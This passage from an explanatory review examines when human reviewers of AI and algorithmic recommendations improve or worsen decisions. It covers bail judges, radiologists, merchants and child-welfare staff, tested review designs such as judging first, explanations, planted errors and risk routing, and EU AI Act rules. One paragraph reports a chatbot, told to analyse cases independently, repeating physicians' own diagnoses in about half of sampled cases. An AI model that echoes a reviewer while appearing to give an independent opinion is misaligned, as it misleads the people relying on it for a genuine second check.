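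Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes do much more damage than the ones it adds. If they do *k* times as much, the left side of the formula is multiplied by *k*. In the bottom row of the table, review is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 4.9. Suppose a wrong herbicide plan destroys a $20,000 crop, while an error the reviewer introduces costs $1,000 in extra weeding. Per 1,000 plans, he saves $160,000 and wastes about $39,000. At eight minutes a plan, the net saving is about $900 per hour of his time. If both kinds of error cost $1,000, he loses the farmers about $31,000, not counting his wages.

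When there are only two options, *r* and *w* are both 1, because rejecting one option means choosing the other. A reviewer who overrides at random has the same catch rate as false rejection rate, so random overrides make decisions worse whenever the advice is right more than half the time.

### Facts the system lacks

A disease-forecasting tool may get its rainfall figures from a weather station several miles away. If a storm soaks a farmer's lower field but misses the station, the tool will underestimate the risk there. A farmer who overrules the tool and sprays that field is using a fact the tool does not have.

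Many professionals believe they have such knowledge. One told Yu and Talwalkar that the best clinicians "personalize their decisions around the patient". People who override good advice for bad reasons may also believe they have it, so the belief needs checking against results.

Some of the best evidence that people can use such knowledge comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at a child welfare hotline there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, which distorted some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done, using records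 of 11,802 referrals.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underrated families for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests staff had picked out families who needed help.

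Staff were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the software flagged as highest-risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. So they rejected 43% of the wrong flags but also about a third of the right ones. According to the formula, overriding at those rates would reduce errors only if more than four in ten flags were wrong. This calculation understates how well staff did, because it counts a flag as right if the software would have given it with correct inputs. Staff also had to consider what the caller had said and how many cases the agency could investigate, so some of their rejections of "right" flags may have been good decisions.

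De-Arteaga and colleagues say the staff succeeded partly because they could use the call and the original records as well as the score. Staff had also learned to judge cases before the software arrived. People hired later might find it harder to notice a wrong score.

### Products with little sales history

People may also do better than a system on cases that are unlike its past data. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. For each product, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and let merchants overrule it in the rest. Overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A new part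 has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know which cars it fits and how many are on the road.

Human adjustments did better overall in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants adjust the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. The two experiments involved different decisions, so comparing them doesn't prove that people should correct a system's inputs and leave its output alone.

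The 24 merchants had 17,476 products between them. The 10% that earned the most gross margin accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. For some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. The merchants may have taken more care over the products that mattered most.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a merchant's knowledge outweighs the noise that he adds. Let *ε* be the forecast's error and *η* the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the error after the change is

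var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Changing the forecasts adds var(*η*) to the variance, so the variance falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*). The merchant must lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low, reliably enough to make up for his random changes. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. But a merchant who knows something useful about a few products can still make the forecasts worse overall if he also tinkers with all the others.

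In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy. Perhaps people cut a forecast sharply only when they have a specific reason, but raise one simply because they are optimistic.

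### Why most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant should go free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines these decisions in an American city where the law directed judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again). An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

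The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with releasing the same share of defendants according to the algorithm's ranking. One judge in ten did better than the algorithm and the rest did worse. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The judges did have extra information. Their reports described the charges and where the defendant lived, and sometimes noted that a defendant might threaten a witness. The algorithm used none of this. The better and worse judges overrode it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that it did use. They seem to have differed in how they used the rest:

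- The worse judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to strong ones, such as the warnings in the report.
- After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores.
- In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

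The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that the study covered only 62 judges. The better group therefore contained about six people, too few to say confidently what makes a judge good at overriding recommendations.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among managers at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test that sorted applicants into three groups, but managers could still hire whom they liked. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing made new employees stay about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often hired someone from the middle group when a top-scoring applicant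 was available ended up with employees who left sooner.

This is weaker evidence than the bail study. A top scorer might have turned the job down, which would look like an exception in the records. A manager might also prefer someone who works well for six months to someone who works badly for a year. Managers who make many exceptions can also do badly on average even if some of those exceptions are excellent.

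### Outcomes that nobody sees

Organisations often see the results of only one side of a disagreement. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten whom the algorithm would detain and detains ten whom it would release. Researchers can count how many of the first ten missed court or were arrested again, but not how many of the second ten would have, because the judge kept them in jail.

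The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether researchers assume that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have misbehaved. Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by relying on the court's almost random assignment of judges to defendants arrested at the same time and place, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar people.

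Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, strict judges release 80%, and 13% of those released misbehave. Lenient judges release 90%, and 14% of those released misbehave. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate suggests that about 15% would misbehave if the court released them all, as an algorithm with that cutoff would. The researchers repeat this for different cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a strict judge can't look skilled just by releasing few people. The result depends on extending the trend correctly, but several ways of doing so gave similar answers.

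*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for blood clots in the lungs, before and after a hospital system introduced AI software. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly.

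Later scans might show whether the radiologist or the software was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't detected, both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologists may have been wrong in those cases, but doctors treat clots with blood thinners, so some clots may have disappeared before the second scan. The patients who returned were probably also sicker than those who didn't. The retail experiment avoided these problems because the company chose at random which stores would follow the software, so it could compare the outcomes of both policies.

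### Telling good reviewers from lucky ones

If a few reviewers improve decisions and the rest make them worse, an organisation would like to know which are which. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no recommendations and 10% are wrong. Of 100 reviewers, 10 catch half of the errors and reject 2% of the correct recommendations. The other 90 catch a fifth of the errors and reject 10% of the correct recommendations.

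| | Ten good reviewers | Ninety other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors removed per 1,000 cases | 50 | 20 |
| Errors added per 1,000 cases | 18 | 90 |
| Errors with review (100 without it) | 68 | 170 |

If the organisation could identify the ten good reviewers and let only them override, it would cut errors by a third in the cases they handle. If it looked only at the group's average, which is about 160 errors per 1,000 cases with equal caseloads, it might conclude that it should abolish review.

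Identifying reviewers whose overrides improve decisions takes a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer's overrides are right 60% of the time. An organisation would need about 190 of them with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the reviewer does better than a coin flip. A reviewer who overrides 18% of cases would have to handle more than 1,000 cases to produce that many overrides. Even then, among 100 reviewers whose overrides are no better than a coin flip, two or three would pass the test by luck.

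A reviewer may also do better than the algorithm on only some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared individual radiologists with algorithms at finding several conditions on chest X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but at least two of them were better on a sizable minority of patients. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, and might have added more if they had also seen the patients' histories, which the algorithms lacked.

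### Radiologists who did not benefit from better predictions

A reviewer with useful information still has to combine it correctly with the system's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. In the part of the experiment that *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) later reanalysed, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

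The AI system, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists moved towards its answers, which improved their accuracy when the predictions were very confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident less accurate. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy, so they had valuable information that the AI system lacked.

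Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Underweighting the prediction would, on its own, only have lost some of its benefit, but treating it as independent can make radiologists less accurate than they would have been without help.

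Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by nine. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance at 50%. The AI system then reports a finding based on the same shadow. If he treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by nine again, he will count the shadow twice and put the chance at 90%.

This result fits the earlier mammogram experiment, in which radiologists often copied wrong ratings. A radiologist can give an AI system too little weight on average and still follow its wrong advice in particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to leave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI system alone.

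### Whether a person and an AI system beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments are close to case-by-case review.

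The average combines two opposite results. People and the AI system together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

| | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

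The AI system was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain the difference. Per 1,000 cases, people removed 170 more errors than they added in the bird task, but added 40 more than they removed in the hotel review task. If they corrected 30% of the wrong verdicts on the reviews, they must also have overturned about 17% of the right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

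Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of these results included a comparison with the AI system alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The margins of error in the two analyses overlap, so the larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that people now add less than they used to.

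The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments it compared differed in other ways too, so dividing tasks this way is worth testing but not proven to work. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is somewhat unfair to review. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, and in a small experiment that partly depends on luck, so its score tends to be too high. An organisation has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. Common measures such as accuracy also count every error equally. By that measure, the reviewer of herbicide plans who turned 20 errors into 51 failed, although he saved the farmers about $121,000.

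## Changes to the review process that have been tested

Telling reviewers to be suspicious makes them catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations. A change to the review process is more useful if it helps reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones, so a test of it has to count both the bad recommendations they accept and the good ones they reject.

### Judging first and other forced pauses

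One change is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation. This should reduce over-reliance, because they have to look at the case and can't start from the system's answer. Researchers call this a form of "cognitive forcing", which means any design that makes people think before they can accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the other three, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

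| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The pauses made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions but no more accurate overall. People also seemed to make less use of right suggestions (last row), though that difference may be due to chance. They rated the designs with pauses as more complex. None of the three clearly beat the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait.

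*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether radiologists do better if they make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI system's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags along with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this one was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are small and uncertain, but they show why radiologists can follow fewer of the AI's errors without making better diagnoses overall.

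The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI system's flags. But Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2025 study in which primary-care physicians changed their treatment recommendations in nearly two-thirds of such conflicts, sometimes inappropriately. Making people commit to an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stick to it when they should.

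In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, who diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Those who used a chatbot from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who judged first did clearly worse, by 8.9 percentage points. Among those who followed the instructions, judging first also took about 15% longer per case. The chatbot usually gave good advice, so the trial is a poor test of whether judging first protects against bad advice.

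The trial also revealed a flaw in how the researchers set up the second opinion. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in a sample of cases the chatbot repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Physicians might take this agreement as confirmation even though the chatbot was partly copying their answers. To get two independent opinions, an organisation has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI system as well as the system's answer from the reviewer.

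Forced pauses do not always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites findings that such designs can make automation bias worse.

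One reason may be that a pause gives people time but no new information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice. A doctor who doubts the AI system's diagnosis gets no help comparing it with the alternatives. The paper proposes showing evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one.

Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation may still be worth some lost time if it makes the public more accepting. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor had made an independent assessment before looking at the AI system's output. This shows that people like the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the arrangement protects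 them.

### When explanations help

Explaining the system's reasons for a recommendation often makes reviewers more willing to accept it, whether the reasons are good or bad. The explanation is meant to help them accept advice based on good reasons and reject advice based on bad ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no more accurate.

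More recent results are similar. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In the 2026 study of skin diagnosis, deferring to an answer shown first was a particular problem when the answer came with a written explanation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found across five experiments with 731 people that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary. For example, if a system recommends refusing a loan because of a missed payment on a particular line of the bank statement, the reviewer can check in seconds. But if the reason given is that the applicant's overall profile resembles those of past defaulters, checking may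 take longer than assessing the application from scratch, so the reviewer is likely to accept the explanation or ignore it.

Leaving part of an explanation for people to work out seems to help less than giving them the full explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. People can check the answers to both tasks fairly easily once they see the full solution, so full explanations might work less well for a medical diagnosis.

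Telling reviewers how often the system fails takes less work than explaining each answer. In the first of three medical experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants learned how often the system was wrong, stated either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error protected them more from the system's biases. But people in Jain and colleagues' study still followed wrong verdicts after reading several warnings.

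### Showing evidence in place of a verdict

A reviewer can also check whether the documents behind a recommendation support it. This should help him catch errors without making him suspicious of everything, provided he reads the documents.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 lay people eight claims to assess, each with an AI system's verdict and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or asked for more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third no real explanation.

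| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect which verdicts people used. If we count a request for more research as a rejection, *d′* was about 1 in all three groups. People could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but they accepted more than a third of the wrong ones and sent more than a quarter of the right ones for further research.

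All but three people opened some of the evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped, but participants were also paid and were asked what they had based each decision on. People who were given an explanation opened fewer documents, perhaps because they felt they already knew what the documents contained.

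The study can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group received it. Some participants also judged the evidence by appearances, treating a document as more credible because it contained statistics. Jain and colleagues' study is a better test because it included people who worked without help. In that study, search results and quotations improved accuracy, but the benefit was no longer clear once participants had become better at fact-checking.

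A system can also describe a case without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight fictional calls about men in a mental health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or the police. *Just Following AI Orders*, which summarises the same experiment, reports that biased recommendations led both clinicians and lay people to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the call, their decisions stayed unbiased.

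This is encouraging, but a flag that people can easily disregard when it is biased may also have little influence when it is right, so an organisation should also test it with good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, found that adding a recommendation to an AI summary of the patient's information made no significant difference.

### Asking for reasons to agree

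Approving is easier than rejecting when reviewers have to justify only their rejections. Requiring reasons for both decisions would remove this incentive to approve and should reduce over-reliance. It might also reduce under-reliance, if having to explain every decision makes reviewers look at cases more carefully.

There is little direct evidence that requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree with a recommendation works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists having people give reasons for acceptance or rejection among the forcing techniques that have reduced over-reliance, but this doesn't show what a reason for agreement adds on its own. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people objected less when objecting took more work, which suggests that requiring reasons only for disagreement may discourage it.

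If reviewers must explain every approval, one who approves 900 of 1,000 recommendations and spends 30 seconds on each explanation will spend seven and a half hours writing. He may instead paste in the system's own explanation, which would take five seconds and wouldn't show that he had checked the recommendation. A more useful rule might require him to name one fact from the original file that would have changed his decision if it had been different. The organisation could ask for this in a random tenth of approvals, as long as the reviewer doesn't learn which ones until he has decided.

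### Planting known errors

An organisation that doesn't know which recommendations are wrong can insert some it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. For AI recommendations, the organisation would also need a reliable way to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

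If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of his catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A colleague who catches 16 of 20 may be no better, because chance could easily produce that difference.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed at one planted error a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | 4 working weeks |
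| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 20 working weeks |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 80 working weeks |

Twenty reviewers could produce 400 results between them in four weeks. That would give the organisation a fairly precise average for the team, but it still would not know which reviewers were good at the job.

The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that broke a reporting rule, so a test using only swapped digits would have greatly overstated how well they caught errors. The organisation should also include recommendations it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

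Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it, because they keep errors common enough for reviewers to expect them. But they can also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose one real recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and planted errors make up 2% of what a reviewer sees. He has a *d′* of 2, thinks missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting good advice, and adjusts his threshold to the errors he encounters. By the earlier formula, planting errors raises his catch rate from 17% to 72%, but also raises his false rejection rate from 0.2% to nearly 8%. For every 10,000 real recommendations, he catches five or six more errors and rejects about 750 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about 140 times as bad as a needless rejection.

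Researchers have planted errors in experiments with professionals, including the mammogram study described earlier. These experiments show that planted errors can reveal over-reliance, but not whether planting them regularly would make a hospital's reviewers better at their jobs.

### Sending people only some of the cases

If an AI system can identify risky cases, an organisation can give those cases more human attention and the rest less. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI.

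In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the number of cancers found at screening.

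| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. We would expect a reduction of that size if about 12% of mammograms had two readers and the rest had one. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

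The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier would be useful, but others might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found harmless cancers.

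The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from routing, because the software also helped the radiologists read the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the evidence for increased detection comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that people can be removed from low-risk cases. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. If nobody had read the mammograms that scored below 10, about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists found would have been missed at screening.

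Routing cases to human reviewers also requires a score that separates risky cases from safe ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI system's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so having people review its least confident answers would have caught few additional errors. An AI critic can select cases instead, but then the organisation has to test the critic.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. A case went to a group discussion if the system's risk score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the radiologists' first opinions independent, as does having them judge before they see the AI's result, but it saves less of their time than replacing one of them with the system.

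### Making oversight work less tedious

People may review badly because the work is dull and seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found this repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

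In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could:

- filter conversations by features such as length
- save conversations for later
- share them with other tutors
- send messages to students
- receive feedback on their comments
- see the assistant behave differently after the researchers rewrote its instructions to reflect those comments.

The tutors valued the filter and sharing most. They also liked getting feedback but wanted it more often. After the changes, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. They still doubted that their work made a difference, and they disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as "the opposite" in another. Changing the interface can't settle what counts as a mistake, because someone has to decide how the assistant ought to behave.

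The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. The tutors used the filter to find conversations that interested them. More interesting work might make people more attentive, but an assistant can also make serious mistakes in boring conversations. An organisation that lets reviewers choose cases should therefore also assign them some at random.

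### Showing reviewers the system's bias

Daish and colleagues tested whether warning people about an AI system's bias would make their own decisions fairer. They asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations so that half were right.

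The researchers measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between decisions about men and women, and about black and white candidates. The gaps were smallest with the charts, and the researchers conclude that the charts made people fairer. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Even if nobody is biased, these gaps shrink as people make more decisions, because lucky and unlucky guesses are more likely to even out. The bottom row shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

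| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendation (16) | With recommendation and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy gap by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the difference in the number of decisions did not matter, but this calculation suggests the difference did. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% with the charts, and people did not agree with the system significantly less often. The charts also lowered the tool's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

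### Which changes have the best evidence

The table ranks the changes by how strong the evidence is that they improve decisions, starting with the strongest.

| Change | Evidence of benefit | Tested on professionals in real work? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing cases by risk, with AI help in reading them | One very large randomised trial found more cancers with less work | Yes, radiologists |
| Showing evidence or a flag in place of a verdict | Individual experiments found better or less biased decisions, but the gain may fade as people improve | No, though clinicians took part in one experiment |
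| Judging first and other forced pauses | Several experiments found less over-reliance, but others did not, and overall accuracy rarely improved | No, though physicians and veterinary radiologists took part in experiments |
| Explanations | Many experiments with mixed results; they help most when they are quick to check | No, though doctors took part in experiments |
| More interesting oversight work | Eight tutors liked some of the changes; nobody measured errors | Yes, tutors |
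| Planted errors | They can measure the catch rate, but whether they improve AI review is largely untested | No, though radiologists took part in an experiment |
| Reasons for agreement | Little direct evidence | No |
| Charts of the system's bias | One experiment, whose result could be due to chance | No |

Planted errors would instead come first for an organisation that mainly wants to know whether its reviewers are any good, because none of the other changes would measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

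## What rules and organisations must provide for review to matter

Reviewers need the authority to reject a recommendation and enough time to read it. If either is missing, even a well-designed review screen is of little use. Both depend on the employer, and a person can still sign every decision without them.

### What a reviewer needs from his employer

Suppose an AI system recommends which benefit claims to refuse, and an officer signs each decision. The rules let him overrule the system, but if every disagreement needs approval from a manager who is hard to reach, he will save his objections for the worst cases. He also needs time, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

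If a reviewer's screen shows only the system's summary of a claim, he may spot faulty reasoning but not a wrong income figure, because the summary repeats it. To check the figure, he needs the payslips or the claimant's phone number. His training has to cover the benefit rules and the ways this particular system fails. General training in AI may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. He also needs to hear how his decisions turned out. If he approves a wrongful refusal and the claimant gives up, he will hear nothing and may think he is doing well.

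The penalties a reviewer faces for mistakes also affect his decisions. Let *a* be the penalty for approving a wrong recommendation and *b* the penalty for rejecting a right one. He minimises his expected penalty by rejecting a recommendation only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the penalty for a mistaken rejection is ten times that for a mistaken approval, this threshold is 91%, so he would approve a recommendation that he thought was 85% likely to be wrong.

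Removing all blame would solve this problem but also give the reviewer less reason to read the file. Matching the penalties to the harm would be better. If wrongly refusing a claim does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, he should reject a recommended refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%. He has an incentive to use that threshold only if his penalty for wrongly refusing a claim is also four times his penalty for wrongly paying one.

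### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who gets public benefits, as well as safety components of certain products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Crop advice is not classed as high-risk, so these rules would probably not have covered the chatbot plan that killed Wu's sesame.

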